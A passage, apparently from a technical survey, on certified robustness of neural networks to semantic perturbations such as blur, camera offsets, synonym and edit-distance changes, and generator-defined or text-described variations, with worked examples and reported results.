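Convolution is linear in the kernel, so the blurred image is the same mixture of two images:

$$x * K(t) = x + t\,(x * B - x).$$

Because the image *x* and the difference *d* = *x* ∗ *B* − *x* are fixed, the formula is a linear layer whose only input is *t*, with weights *d* and biases *x*. It needs no enclosure, Lipschitz constant or interpolation grid. It also needs no clipping, because an average of pixel values between 0 and 1 stays in that range.

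Take a row of three pixels with values 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, black beyond the edges, and a kernel with three weights of 1/3. The fully blurred values are

$$\tfrac{0 + 0.9 + 0.3}{3} = 0.4, \qquad \tfrac{0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6}{3} = 0.6, \qquad \tfrac{0.3 + 0.6 + 0}{3} = 0.3 .$$

The layer in front of the network then computes

$$(0.9 - 0.5t,\;\; 0.3 + 0.3t,\;\; 0.6 - 0.3t).$$

At *t* = 0.5 the row is 0.65, 0.45 and 0.45, which is also what the mixed kernel (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) gives directly.

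Suppose the network's margin is the sum of the first two pixels minus 0.9. The exact margin is 0.3 − 0.2*t*, which never falls below 0.1, so the network is robust. IBP computes each pixel's range separately, then combines the lowest first pixel (0.4) with the lowest second pixel (0.3), which gives a bound of −0.2. No image in the family has both values, because the first pixel is lowest at full blur and the second at no blur. IBP needs the range of *t* split into four equal pieces before every bound is positive. CROWN expresses the margin in terms of *t* and gets 0.1 without splitting.

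IBP can do as well here if the program merges the blur layer with the network's own first linear layer. With weights *W* and biases *b*, the merged layer is

$$W(x + t\,d) + b = (Wx + b) + t\,(Wd).$$

The intervals after this layer are exact, because the changes in different pixels cancel inside *Wd* before IBP takes absolute values. In the example, the effect of *t* on the margin has size 0.2 with merging and 0.8 without it. Merging requires one extra pass through the first layer for each image. It helps only in that layer, because after the first ReLU, IBP again treats the neurons as if they varied independently, although they all depend on the same *t*.

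The certified loss from pixel training needs only one change, which is to replace the box around the pixels with an interval for *t*:

$$L_{\text{blur}} = \kappa\, L(m(x)) + (1-\kappa)\, L\bigl(\underline{m}[0, T]\bigr),$$

where *T* is the greatest strength to certify. Training can raise *T* slowly from zero, as pixel training does with ε. The second term, unlike its counterpart for rotations, covers the whole family in a single pass, so it is an upper bound on the worst loss anywhere in the family.

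That bound may still be loose. A three-pixel blur changes a pixel next to a sharp black-and-white edge by 1/3, and changes a white line one pixel wide by 2/3. A change of 1/3 is 85 steps of the brightness scale, more than ten times the larger of the usual CIFAR-10 radii. A certificate for a pixel box of the usual size therefore does not cover full-strength blur, except on pictures with very little contrast. Training with such wide intervals may require splitting the range of *t* after all, though with one parameter, halving the width of the pieces only doubles their number.

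*Certified Training for Convolutional Perturbations* (July 2026) applies certified training to convolutional perturbations such as motion blur. The work is motivated by camera shake, which blurs images while a system is running. Vision models that fail on slightly blurred images are hard to use in critical applications.

The guarantee covers the mixtures and nothing else. A mixture at half strength resembles the sharp picture with a faint smear laid over it. A camera that holds still for half the exposure and shakes for the rest would record roughly that. A steady but shorter movement would not. With a five-pixel kernel, for instance, the mixed weights are

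$$(0.2t,\;\; 0.2t,\;\; 1 - 0.8t,\;\; 0.2t,\;\; 0.2t),$$

and no value of *t* turns them into the three-pixel kernel (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). To cover both blurs, the layer needs a second input, with a separate strength for each kernel. The layer stays linear. But if the verifier lets both strengths range freely from 0 to 1, it also admits combinations in which the original image has a negative weight, which are not blurs at all, unless it can add the condition that the two strengths sum to at most 1.

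Blur weakens fine detail and leaves broad shapes alone, so it can also be described by spatial frequency, the fineness of the patterns that make up an image. Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio (2025), in *Robustness to Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, point out that existing verification and certified training deal with changes to pixels or latent codes, but networks are also vulnerable to changes in the frequencies. They develop verification and certified training for these changes. Turning frequencies back into pixels is a linear operation too, so limits on the frequency components again lead to a linear layer before the network. But blur has only one input, its strength, while an image has as many frequency components as pixel values.

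### A robot whose camera has moved

A robot's camera can be slightly out of position because its mount has shifted, metal has expanded with heat, or the original calibration was slightly off. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, study how such errors affect a visuomotor policy, a network that turns camera images into robot arm movements. Their variation family has six parameters: three rotations within ±1 degree and three displacements within ±1 millimetre.

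Homographies can describe a moving camera only when the scene is flat, and a table with a bowl and a cabinet isn't flat. The image encoder is also an obstacle because it is ResNet18, an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, and bounds become too loose to be useful after passing through that many layers.

Huang and colleagues therefore do not compute bounds through the encoder. They freeze it and compress its output to a code of 32 numbers, which a much smaller network turns into the next ten movement commands of seven numbers each. They train only the small network on sets, and each set is a box around the code. To choose the size of the box, they moved the simulated camera at random in 180 situations, recorded how far the code shifted, and took the size that covered 95% of the shifts. So the box comes from a sample of camera positions, whereas the sets for rotation and blur come from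 a formula.

To carry the box through the small network they use zonotopes. A zonotope stores a centre *c* and a matrix of generators *G*, and contains every point

$$c + G\beta, \qquad \beta_k \in [-1, 1] \text{ for every } k .$$

Each β<sub>k</sub> is a shared dial. In the two-input network used earlier to explain IBP, the inputs are *x*₁ = 0.6 + 0.1β₁ and *x*₂ = 0.4 + 0.1β₂. The hidden neurons become *h*₁ = 0.2 + 0.1β₁ − 0.1β₂ and *h*₂ = 1.0 + 0.1β₁ + 0.1β₂, and the margin *h*₂ − 2*h*₁ − 0.1 becomes

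$$0.5 - 0.1\beta_1 + 0.3\beta_2 .$$

Its minimum is 0.1, the exact answer that IBP missed, because the zonotope records which neurons depend on which input. A ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds a new variable for the error it introduces. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced the policy's smooth activation functions with ReLUs, which introduce no error when the sign of their input is certain.

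The training loss has no correct class to work with, so it penalises the width of the output set:

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\, \max(0,\; \bar\rho - r_{\text{target}}).$$

The first term measures how well the policy copies the demonstrations. The average width $\bar\rho$ is the largest half-width of any command, relative to the size of the whole block of commands, averaged over the batch. At each step, λ grows if the width exceeds its target and shrinks if it is below. The loss thus treats the target as an upper limit on the width, whereas CGT's loss for steering angles keeps pushing the width towards zero.

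The final guarantee is probabilistic and comes from a technique called conformal calibration. After training, Huang and colleagues take 200 starting situations and draw one random camera position for each. They record the largest change in any movement command, excluding the gripper, over 16 moments of each run, then sort the 200 results. The 199th smallest is the 99% radius. If a new situation and camera position are drawn the same way, the new result is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of 201, so it falls within the radius with a probability of at least 199/201, just over 99%.

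The radius does not hold for every camera position in the six-parameter box. If one position in 200 made the arm lurch, the radius could exclude that position and still be correct. It is also valid only if real cameras drift the way the random draws do, with every offset in the box equally likely. A deterministic certificate would avoid both limits, but it would require a proved link between the camera's position and the code, which Huang and colleagues name as the missing step. If a shift in the code is known to lie inside a given box, the zonotope bounds the change in the commands with certainty. In their tests, the box used in training covered all the shifts in 76% to 100% of runs, depending on the random seed.

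They compared four ways of fine-tuning the same policy on a simulated task from LIBERO-10, a set of robot manipulation tasks. The arm has to put a black bowl in the bottom drawer of a cabinet and close the drawer. The table gives the 99% radius in the units of the robot's commands, so lower is better.

| Seed | Imitation only | Matching outputs on original and moved views | Adversarial training on the same box of codes | Set-based training |
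|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.220 | 0.173 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.181 | 0.201 | 0.138 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.191 | 0.186 | 0.114 | 0.077 |
| Median | 0.191 | 0.201 | 0.138 | 0.111 |

Set-based training gave the smallest radius with every seed. It also kept the success rate at 85% or more with and without the camera offset, which adversarial training failed to do with seed 1. On 100 further starting situations, the radius held in 99% to 100% of cases. Some of the gain might have come from the imitation-only policy never having seen the right camera offsets. But when Huang and colleagues trained policies on images with random six-parameter offsets, adding the set-based term cut the average radius from 0.171 to 0.101.

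Set-based training has a modest lead over adversarial training in these sampled results and a much larger one in the bounds. For the set-based policy, the zonotope is typically about 16 times as wide as the largest deviation an attack finds in the same box. For the other three policies, the ratio is above 500. The same gap appears with adversarial training against pixel perturbations. Even a factor of 16 is large, so a deterministic radius taken from these bounds would be far wider than the sampled one.

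The results are more limited across all ten LIBERO-10 tasks, where only three set-based policies and one ordinary policy reached 85% success in a test with a single seed. The small size of the code also matters. When training used the encoder's raw output of 1,024 numbers instead of the 32-number code, it still reached narrow widths, but the policy no longer performed well enough to pass.

Controllers without such an encoder can have deterministic bounds. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues pass whole sets of perturbed inputs through a controller while it learns by trial and error, and penalise the size of the output set. Formal verifiers could certify these controllers for input changes up to nine times larger than they could for controllers trained with standard reinforcement learning.

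### Synonyms and the boxes around them

Words change in discrete steps, unlike brightness, which can change by any amount. The usual variation family for text is defined by a list of allowed replacements for each word and contains every sentence these lists can produce. With five options for each of 20 words, including the original, there are 5²⁰ sentences, or about 95 trillion. This set is finite but too large to run the network on every sentence in it.

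Networks for text begin by looking up an embedding for each word, a vector of numbers learned from data. This gives IBP something to hold on to. For every position in the sentence, take the smallest and largest value of each coordinate over the allowed words. Suppose the embeddings have two coordinates and the options are

- "good" at (0.6, 0.2)
- "great" at (0.8, 0.1)
- "fine" at (0.4, 0.3)

The enclosing box is then [0.4, 0.8] × [0.1, 0.3]. It contains the three words and many points that don't correspond to any word. If a neuron adds the two coordinates, its outputs for the three words are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, but its outputs over the whole box range from 0.5 to 1.1.

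Under this definition, each word can be replaced independently of the others, so a separate box for each position is loose only within each word. A rotation moves all the pixels together, and treating them as independent causes most of the looseness. In this respect, word substitutions are more like pixel perturbations than like rotations, which helps to explain why plain IBP was usable on text several years before anyone used it to train for rotations. Training can also shrink the boxes, because their widths affect the certified loss. If the embeddings or the layer right after them can change, gradient descent moves the allowed synonyms closer together.

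Two papers introduced this approach in 2019. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia and colleagues used IBP with boxes around synonym sets. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* applied the idea to typing errors that replace a character with one of its neighbours on an English keyboard. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain why the method depends on such short lists of allowed substitutions.

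Suppose the family allowed any single character to become any other. A text of 200 characters in an alphabet of 60 then has 11,800 variants. Because the change may happen at any position, the box at every position has to include the whole alphabet. The boxes can't encode the limit of one change, so together they contain every possible text of 200 characters. The symbol-substitution paper avoids this by drawing the box after the layer that pools all positions into one vector, where a single replacement has a limited effect. This requires running the first layers separately for every variant, which can mean tens of thousands of runs for long texts.

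### Counting edits

Real typing errors also drop and add characters. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, so "cat" and "cart" are at distance 1. IBP can't directly handle the set of texts within a given Levenshtein distance, because it requires inputs of fixed length and one insertion shifts every later character by one position.

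LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, does without intervals. It bounds how much a single edit can change the margin between the correct class *y* and another class *i*. If *S* and *S′* are two texts, *d*<sub>Lev</sub> is their Levenshtein distance and *G<sub>i</sub>* is such a bound, then

$$|m_i(S) - m_i(S')| \;\le\; G_i \cdot d_{\text{Lev}}(S, S').$$

A margin of *m<sub>i</sub>*(*S*) therefore survives at least *m<sub>i</sub>*(*S*)/*G<sub>i</sub>* edits, rounded down, and the certified radius is the smallest such number over all the other classes. SortNet's certificates for pixel perturbations use the same principle. Its main attraction, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), is that one ordinary run of the network yields both the prediction and the certificate.

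The bound for a convolutional text classifier is a product with one factor for each stage:

$$G_i = \|w_y - w_i\|_r \;\cdot\; \prod_{l} M(K^{(l)}) \;\cdot\; M(E), \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{r} = 1 .$$

*M*(*E*) is the most that one edit can change the embeddings. A replacement counts as the distance between the old and new characters' vectors, and an insertion or deletion counts as the length of the inserted or deleted character's vector. *M*(*K*<sup>(l)</sup>) is the most that convolutional layer *l* can amplify a change. It equals the sum of the norms of the layer's weight matrices, one for each position in the kernel. The first factor comes from the last layer, which adds up all positions and multiplies the sum by the class weights *w*. The norms of vectors inside the network use the exponent *p*, and the norm of the class weights uses *r*.

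Suppose an alphabet has two letters, "a" with the embedding 0.5 and "b" with the embedding −0.3. One edit then causes a change of at most 0.8, the distance between the embeddings. A convolution with the weights 0.5 and 0.25 spreads this change over two positions, as 0.4 and 0.2, for a total of 0.6. ReLUs can't increase this total. If the class weights differ by 2, then *G* = 2 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.2. Two edits can therefore reduce the margin by at most 2.4, so a text with a margin of 2.5 keeps its class.

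Brau and colleagues note that multiplying the layers' constants usually gives a figure far too pessimistic to be useful for an ordinary network, so training has to keep the constants small and the margins large. LipsLev trains its classifiers to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. When *G* is 1, the margin directly gives a number of edits.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested LipsLev on four datasets of news and reviews. On AG-News, where the task is to sort news articles by topic, certified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. LipsLev was four orders of magnitude faster at verification than existing methods on AG-News, and up to seven orders of magnitude faster on the other datasets. It was also the only method that could certify more than one edit.

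These guarantees are weak, since fewer than two in five articles have a proof against even a single typing error. But the set is hard to certify against. A text of 200 characters in an alphabet of 60 has roughly 24,000 neighbours at distance 1 and hundreds of millions at distance 2, and *G* has to allow for the most damaging edit anywhere in any text. The low scores probably come partly from the bound and partly from the limits it puts on the network, but the certified figures alone don't show how much each contributes.

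Edit distance also does not measure changes in meaning. One edit turns "not" into "now", which can reverse the verdict of a film review, so a certificate that the classifier's answer stays the same after that edit may guarantee a wrong answer. This matters less for news topics, because changing a single letter rarely changes an article's topic from sport to business. Synonym lists avoid most such cases, but they depend on whoever compiled them, and a good substitute in one sentence can be a bad one in another.

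LipsLev covers convolutional classifiers, while modern language models are transformers, which rely on attention layers. According to Brau and colleagues, attention is the only standard layer without a finite Lipschitz constant, so multiplying one constant per layer does not work for unmodified transformers. Groups led by Shi in 2020 and Bonaert in 2021 verified transformers against synonym substitution, using IBP and zonotopes, but their methods allow only replacements, which keep the length of the text fixed.

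## Choosing the variation family, or learning it from data

Someone has to decide which changes a variation family includes, and the verifier does not check that decision. A family defined by edit distance includes typos that reverse a sentence's meaning, while one defined by a synonym list excludes typos altogether. Rotation and blur raise the same problem.

A good variation family contains the changes that occur in use, and every input in it keeps the label of the original. It also has few parameters, and a verifier can tightly bound the network's outputs over it. A certificate means little if the family fails on labels or coverage, and a verifier will rarely produce one if there are many parameters or the bounds are loose. These requirements conflict, because wider coverage usually takes more parameters and brings the family closer to inputs with a different label.

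### Where a 6 becomes a 9

A network can't be robust on two images with different labels if their perturbation sets overlap, because it assigns only one class to any image in both sets. Rotations of up to 90 degrees either way are enough to cause this overlap between a handwritten 6 and the same figure turned upside down and labelled 9. Turning the 6 left by 90 degrees and the 9 right by 90 degrees gives the same picture.

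Training can't resolve this conflict. If the network's margin for 6 over 9 on the shared picture is *m*, its margin for 9 over 6 is −*m*, and the average loss is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\ln(1+e^{-m}) + \ln(1+e^{m})\bigr] \;\ge\; \ln 2 \approx 0.69 .$$

The minimum is at *m* = 0, so training pushes the network towards indecision between the two classes.

Handwriting slants, so the safe limit on rotation is below 90 degrees. Certified Geometric Training used rotations of up to 30 degrees on MNIST, and *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) went up to 45. An 8 keeps its label at any angle, so a developer could set a separate limit for each class. Pixel boxes also have a limit, because at ε = 0.5 the box around every image contains the same uniform grey picture.

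### How breadth changes the verdict on blur

A variation family can preserve every image's label and still omit most of the variations a camera produces. For example, the mixture of a sharp image and one fully blurred copy, described earlier, covers only one direction and one pattern of motion. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues call this a restricted perturbation in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) and compare it with two broader kinds of perturbation set.

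In their universal perturbation, every kernel entry that the blur line crosses varies on its own. To cover a range of angles, they free every entry that the line crosses as it turns. The dual perturbation adds independent noise to the pixels:

$$x' = x + \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\,(x * U_{ij}) + r, \qquad |r_k| \le 0.04 .$$

The kernel *U<sub>ij</sub>* has a single 1 at position (*i*, *j*), so *x* ∗ *U<sub>ij</sub>* is a shifted copy of the image, and *z<sub>ij</sub>* sets how much of that copy to add. The expression is linear in *z* and *r*, so it can be written as one extra layer before the network, like the simpler blur.

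The table gives results for horizontal motion blur, with α,β-CROWN as the verifier and a limit of 30 seconds per check. The 300 checks cover networks from five benchmarks.

| Perturbation set | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 169 (56.3%) | 73 | 58 |
| Universal | 135 (45.0%) | 120 | 45 |
| Dual, noise on half the pixels | 75 (25.0%) | 163 | 62 |
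| Dual, noise on all pixels | 50 (16.7%) | 206 | 44 |

The paper's supplement presents the fall from 56.3% to 16.7% as a sign that networks that look robust to blur are vulnerable. Timeouts alone don't explain the fall, because even if every undecided check were a robust case, the dual figure would be 31.3%, far below the 56.3% proved for the restricted set.

Letting the kernel vary accounts for about 11 points of the drop, and the noise for another 28. A change of 0.04 is ten steps on the brightness scale, slightly more than the larger of the usual CIFAR-10 radii, so much of the difference comes from adding a pixel perturbation of about the usual size. The kernel matters more on other networks. For one trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, noise of up to 0.01 alone gave no counterexamples. When the kernel entries could also change by 0.1, 85% of the checks had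 a counterexample.

The networks' earlier training made a large difference. Duong and colleagues found counterexamples that looked similar to the original in 24% of the checks on a group of robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks, and in 99% of the checks on the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet networks.

The lower score may understate robustness in practice. A vibrating car camera produces blur and sensor noise together, which favours the dual set. But sensor noise is random, whereas certification must hold for the worst possible noise pattern. The set also contains images that no blur produces, because Duong and colleagues limit each weight of the blur kernel separately and put no condition on their sum. In a real blur kernel the weights sum to 1, so an evenly grey area stays equally grey. If five weights can each rise by 0.2, that area can become twice as bright.

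A more flexible set of kernels can still miss part of a narrower one. Duong and colleagues prove that universal kernels include all restricted kernels, but only if the weights' ranges are wide enough. For example, full-strength blur over five pixels lowers the central weight from 1 to 0.2. If the ranges only let weights increase, the universal set excludes that blur.

More parameters also make verification harder. In one group of 300 checks on general kernels of up to 9 by 9 entries, 87 were undecided when a fifth of the entries could vary, and 162 when all of them could. The number of counterexamples fell from 99 to 65. Freeing more entries can only add failures, so the number fell because of the time limit, not because robustness improved.

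### Learning a family from examples

Fog, snow and dusk have no simple formula, but people can collect pictures of them. A learned family replaces the formula *P*(*x*, θ) with a generative model, a network trained to produce images. Wong and Kolter use a conditional variational autoencoder, which they build and use as follows:

1. **Collect pairs.** Each pair contains an image *x* and a changed version *x̃*, such as the same photograph in fog.
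2. **Encode the change.** An encoder network receives both images and outputs a distribution over short codes *z*.
3. **Rebuild the changed image.** A generator *g* receives *x* and a code and tries to reproduce *x̃*.
4. **Predict the codes from *x* alone.** A third network, the prior, outputs a mean μ(*x*) and a spread σ(*x*) for each number in the code. The training loss penalises poor reconstructions and any mismatch between the encoder's distribution and the prior's.
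5. **Define the set.** After training, drop the encoder and let the code range over a ball of radius ρ around the predicted mean:

$$S(x) = \{\, g(x,\ \mu(x) + u\,\sigma(x)) : \|u\| \le \rho \,\}.$$

The ball is simple, but its image under *g* can be a complicated set of pictures. Its few dimensions are the family's parameters.

Wong and Kolter trained such a model on CIFAR-10 images with 12 kinds of corruption, including fog, frost, motion blur and JPEG compression. The radius largely determines which corruptions the family contains. At ρ = 5, it includes all the motion blur, defocus blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out fog, frost and snow. A claim such as "robust up to radius 5" therefore can't be interpreted until someone checks which images lie within that radius.

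To test coverage, they take a real changed image and search for the closest picture in the set:

$$\min_{\|u\| \le \rho} \; d\bigl(g(x, \mu(x)+u\,\sigma(x)),\ \tilde{x}\bigr),$$

where *d* is a measure of distance such as mean squared error. They say that a set with a small enough error has the "necessary subset" property. They also prove that good values of the model's training loss imply small errors, and they measure the error on test images. It averaged 0.005 for the corruptions and 0.006 for a second family, learned from a dataset of about a thousand scenes photographed under 25 lighting conditions.

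They then trained CIFAR-10 classifiers adversarially, with an attack that searches the latent ball instead of a pixel box. The table compares these classifiers with ones trained in other ways. The last two columns give accuracy when an attack chooses the latent code.

| Training | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Attack, ρ = 3.9 (%) | Attack, ρ = 10.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
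| Directly on corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| On random images from the generator | 94.5 | 90.5 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial, latent ball | 94.6 | 90.3 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
| Adversarial, pixel box | 89.7 | 71.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

Clean accuracy barely drops, but none of these figures is a certificate. Wong and Kolter used randomised smoothing in the latent space to get probabilistic certificates. One smoothed classifier certified 66.1% of the test images at radius 2.7 and 15.3% at 3.9, but no classifier certified any at 10.2.

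The lighting results are less favourable. The task was to label the material at each point of a scene. Compared with training directly on the photographs, adversarial training on the latent ball raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered accuracy under ordinary lighting changes from 45.2% to 41.7%.

Pairs are hard to collect, since someone has to photograph the same scene twice. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) learn models of natural variation from unlabelled data. According to Wong and Kolter, they do this by translating between whole datasets, so the images don't need to be paired. Robey and colleagues then train classifiers on the generated variations, but without a certificate. They found that a variation model learned on one dataset can be reused on another.

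### Verifying the generator and the classifier together

A deterministic certificate for a learned family needs bounds on the generator followed by the classifier. The verifier treats the two as one network whose only input is the latent code *u*, just as Semantify-NN places a brightness layer before a classifier. As with brightness and blur, the bounds are much tighter if the verifier traces the margin back to *u* instead of using a separate range for each pixel.

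Generators add a difficulty of their own. Most end in sigmoids, S-shaped functions that keep pixel values between 0 and 1, while the best verifiers specialise in ReLUs. A CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072 sigmoids, one for each value in the image. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, refine the bounds on these sigmoids only where a proof needs it:

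1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and run the verifier.
2. If the verifier proves robustness, stop. Otherwise, take the counterexample it returns and compare each sigmoid's output with the true value. The counterexample may, for instance, give an output of 0.4 for an input of 0, where a sigmoid really outputs 0.5.
3. If all the values are right, the counterexample is real. If some are wrong, add a bound made of two straight pieces that meet at the true point, which excludes the false value, and run the verifier again.

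With one CIFAR-10 generator for fog, this raised the average certified radius from 0.273 to 0.287 and the average time from 34 to 141 seconds.

For each variation, Wu and colleagues took classifiers that had ordinary training and tested them on 100 correctly classified images. The table shows how many of those images they certified at three latent radii.

| Learned variation | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
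|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shearing | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These radii are small. They are in units of the spread σ(*x*), and a normally distributed number falls within 0.1 standard deviations of its mean only 8% of the time, and within 0.5 only 38%. Even with a single latent dimension, a certificate at radius 0.5 would miss most of the changes that are likely under the prior. Rotation and shearing have the lowest scores, but they don't need a generator because they have exact formulas.

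The method verifies networks but does not train them. Wu and colleagues also used it to compare training methods. On MNIST at radius 0.1, 62.4% of images were certifiable after ordinary training and 73.8% after adversarial training on pixel perturbations. The share rose to 86.6% after training on generated images, a method from Robey and colleagues, even though its loss contained no bounds. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) contrasts these deterministic guarantees with the probabilistic ones of Wong and Kolter.

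### Following a path through the latent space

Tight bounds are hard to compute for generators. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image, then connect the two codes with a straight line. The decoder maps this line to images of a head turning from one side to the other. In pixel space the path is strongly curved, so any convex shape that contains it also contains blends of the two end images. On a smaller MNIST version of the task, two zonotope-based verifiers proved nothing.

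Their own verifier, ApproxLine, follows the path itself. A ReLU network bends a straight line only where the input of some neuron crosses zero, so the path remains a chain of straight segments. The number of segments can grow exponentially with depth, so ApproxLine limits it by replacing runs of short segments with boxes. In one example, a ReLU layer turns four segments into six, and ApproxLine puts the first five, which make up 60% of the path, into one box. If the classifier assigns the right class to the whole box but the last segment is in doubt, it is right on at least 60% of the path. That minimum is certain because it comes from exact bounds rather than sampling.

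Mirman and colleagues proved that, as a head turned, a detector of 40 facial attributes gave the same answer for at least 32 of them along the entire path. They also added a moustache to a face by moving its code in a fixed direction, and proved that 30 attributes stayed the same. "No beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the path. That interval is narrow, but people could disagree about whether a face with a growing moustache should keep the label.

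ApproxLine needs a path with one parameter and works only as a verifier. Its running time also depends on the decoder, which had about 74,000 neurons, three times as many as the detector.

Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, leave the decoder out of the proof. They split the classifier into early layers, which compute features, and a final part, which picks the class. They attach an invertible layer that maps the features to latent codes, and train it with a decoder so that the codes correspond to recognisable pictures. The verifier maps a set of codes back through the invertible layer to a set of features, then passes those features through the final part of the classifier.

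The new method is much faster. For a gender classifier on 64-by-64-pixel faces, it certified 99 of 100 paths between mirrored heads, in 0.4 seconds each. When the proof included a small decoder, the verifier certified 61 paths and found counterexamples on the other 39. With a large decoder, it certified none and left 58 undecided.

The gap between 61 and 99 is again partly due to breadth, because the two methods cover different sets. One includes whatever blurred pictures the decoder produces between the two heads, and the other includes features that may not correspond to any picture. The classifier's early layers also help define the family it has to withstand. Hanspal and Lomuscio reply that these layers play the same role as a separate encoder. But when they decoded the failures found on faces, only 34% gave a picture that the full classifier got wrong. A short search nearby found a genuine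 failure in every remaining case.

This method also only verifies networks, and it still depends on having few parameters. When all latent dimensions varied at once, it could certify a radius of at most 0.01, and only in fewer than 10% of cases.

None of these works uses a training loss that includes deterministic bounds over a latent set. Such a loss would look like the one for blur, with the latent ball replacing the range of blur strengths.

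The generator is likely to be the obstacle. In pixel training, the weights adapt until the IBP intervals are narrow. A fixed generator can't adapt, so the intervals may be too wide before they reach the classifier. Training the generator for tight bounds as well might help, but it would make its outputs somewhat less realistic. However, Hanspal, De Palma and Lomuscio, in their 2025 work on frequencies, count latent codes among the changes that certified training has addressed.

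### Variations described in words

A generator needs examples of every variation it is to produce. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for examples by describing the variation in a sentence. (This is a different group from the one behind Certified Geometric Training.) The paper uses CLIP, which maps images and texts to vectors of length 1 in a shared space. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector *z* with the vector *u<sub>c</sub>* of a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a gyoza", and choosing the class whose vector is most similar.

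Two prompts define a variation, for example "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their vectors span a plane. The method splits *z* into a part of length *r* inside the plane and a remainder *z*<sub>⊥</sub>, then rotates only the part in the plane:

$$\gamma(\varphi) = r(\cos\varphi\; e_1 + \sin\varphi\; e_2) + z_\perp ,$$

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are perpendicular directions in the plane. CLIP's score for a class is linear in the image vector, so the margin between any two classes has the form

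$$m(\varphi) = A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C .$$

The prediction can change only at angles where such a margin is zero, and trigonometry gives those angles exactly. With *A* = 0.06, *B* = −0.08 and *C* = 0, the margin reaches zero at tan φ = 0.75, or about 37 degrees, and the prediction is certain to hold from 0 up to that angle. The method needs no relaxation, generator or training.

For one photograph of gyoza, the prediction stayed the same for the first 77% of the path toward "triangular" and then changed to samosa. It never changed on the path toward "on a plate". A triangular gyoza is still a gyoza, but the nearest real photographs to the final "triangular" vector were of samosas, so the gyoza label may no longer have been correct by the end of that path.

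The certificate covers a path of vectors, and nothing guarantees that a real image maps to any of them. Yang, Montague and colleagues allow for this with a misalignment budget δ. The prediction remains certain for every vector within δ of the path if the margin satisfies

$$m(\varphi) > \delta\,\|u_c - u_{c'}\| .$$

They tried a range of budgets but did not estimate the real misalignment. Since the margin cannot exceed the distance between the two prompts, no certificate is possible at a budget of 1. That budget corresponds to a similarity of 0.5 between an image and its matching text, but matching pairs in CLIP commonly score only about 0.3.

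To check each path, they compared it with one fitted to a sequence of real images, and measured how much the two differed in the share of the path where the prediction stayed the same. For cars in different colours, the average difference was 11.3 percentage points, compared with 32.8 for a straight line between the first and last images. For aircraft seen from different angles, the average difference between the two paths was 26.8 points. CLIP ranked the real images by how well they matched the prompt, so the test isn't fully independent of the model.

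### Images from a generator and images from the world

A proof over a learned family covers only the images the generator can produce, but the network will also be used on other images. In the extreme case, a generator meant to add fog always returns the original image, whatever its latent code. The perturbation set then contains only that image, so every correctly classified image is certified as robust to fog. Hanspal and Lomuscio warn of a milder version, in which the decoder can't reproduce some attribute and verification wrongly suggests that the classifier is robust to it.

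Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but reply that a failed proof yields a counterexample, which a person can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This helps to repair generators that produce unrealistic images, but not those that leave out realistic ones, because a successful proof yields no counterexample to inspect.

Held-out data can reveal what the set is missing. The useless fog generator would fail Wong and Kolter's coverage test because its only picture is far from any real foggy photograph. But the test covers only the kinds of change that someone recorded, and only a sample of each. The lighting data include 30 test scenes, and even if all 30 passed, the failure rate on new scenes could be nearly 10% at the 95% confidence level. The measured errors are also small but not zero, so the real changed photograph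 usually lies just outside the set.

A proof can absorb an error of known size. If every real image is within β of some generated image at every pixel, it is enough to certify the enlarged set

$$\{\, g(x,\ \mu(x)+u\,\sigma(x)) + r : \|u\| \le \rho,\ |r_k| \le \beta \,\}.$$

This is a dual perturbation with a generator in place of the blur kernel. It would require a limit on the largest error at any pixel, whereas Wong and Kolter report average errors. It could also reduce accuracy substantially, since noise of 0.04 lowered accuracy by 28 points in the blur experiment.

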